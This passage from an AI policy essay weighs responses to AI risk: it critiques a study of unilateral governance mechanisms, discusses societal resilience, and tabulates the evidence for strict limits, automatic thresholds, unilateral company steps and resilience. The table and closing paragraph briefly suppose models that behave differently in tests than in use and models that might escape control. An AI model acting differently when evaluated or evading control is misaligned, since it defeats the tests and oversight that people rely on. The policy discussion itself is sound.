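Rosenbacke and colleagues report that almost every mechanism began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But they did not code how each mechanism began or who started it, so readers cannot check this finding. Some entries contradict it. Two governments agreed on the missile inspections of 1987, and an international committee set the bank capital rules. The list also leaves out small steps that led nowhere. The researchers describe the examples as illustrations, not as evidence that the mechanisms would work for AI. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, the kind of product their proposal would encourage companies to buy.

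### Making society harder to harm

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI will transform society but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. They want to reform institutions and use many defences alongside alignment, and they call society's resilience the most neglected of these defences. To build resilience, a hospital could practise working without AI, for example, and a water company could keep manual controls.

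Resilience has a big advantage over limits on developers because it protects people from models criminals have already copied, foreign companies that ignore American law, and failures nobody predicted. It also does not require agreement on when superintelligence might arrive. A hospital that can work without its computers is better prepared for an ordinary power cut too.

But society may not adapt fast enough. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If the number of attacks doubled every six months, a measure that halved the damage from each attack would offset only six months of growth. Resilience also cannot reverse extinction or a permanent loss of control. Moving quickly has dangers too. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*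 (Neely, 2026) mentions the objection that organisations that redesign themselves too fast may break controls they later wish they had kept.

### What evidence would favour each response?

Waiting can work only if the time between the first sign of a danger and serious harm is longer than the time needed to recognise the danger, agree on a rule and make companies comply. OpenAI took about two months to understand the first signs of trouble, and the first steps under the White House Accord are due five months after that. If serious harm followed the first signs by a year, a promise like the Accord could arrive in time, but a new law that took as long as California's SB 53 (31 months) could not.

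A common plan is to require transparency first and add stricter rules once the evidence is clear. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that this plan looks naive if powerful AI is only one or two years away, as Amodei then expected. Amodei has since asked for binding limits as well.

| Response | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits now | New dangers appear suddenly, and companies repeatedly weaken rules before they apply | Dangers appear gradually, and governments quickly stop them |
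| Automatic thresholds | Tests predict later incidents, and separate inspectors get the same results | Models behave differently in tests, or legislators loosen limits as models approach them |
| Small steps by one company | Published challenges change decisions, and rivals copy the practice | Companies publish more but build and release models as before |
| Resilience | Incidents increase but damage falls and services recover faster | One failure spreads widely, or recovery takes longer each year |

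Governments can combine these responses, and the choice should depend partly on whether the harm is reversible. Trials and resilience suit a hiring program that a company can switch off, provided the people it treated unfairly can get compensation. Thresholds are more useful when developers train models that might escape control, because legislators can agree on what should happen if a model crosses a threshold before they agree on how dangerous the models are. They would have to tighten those thresholds into strict limits if the tests proved unreliable.
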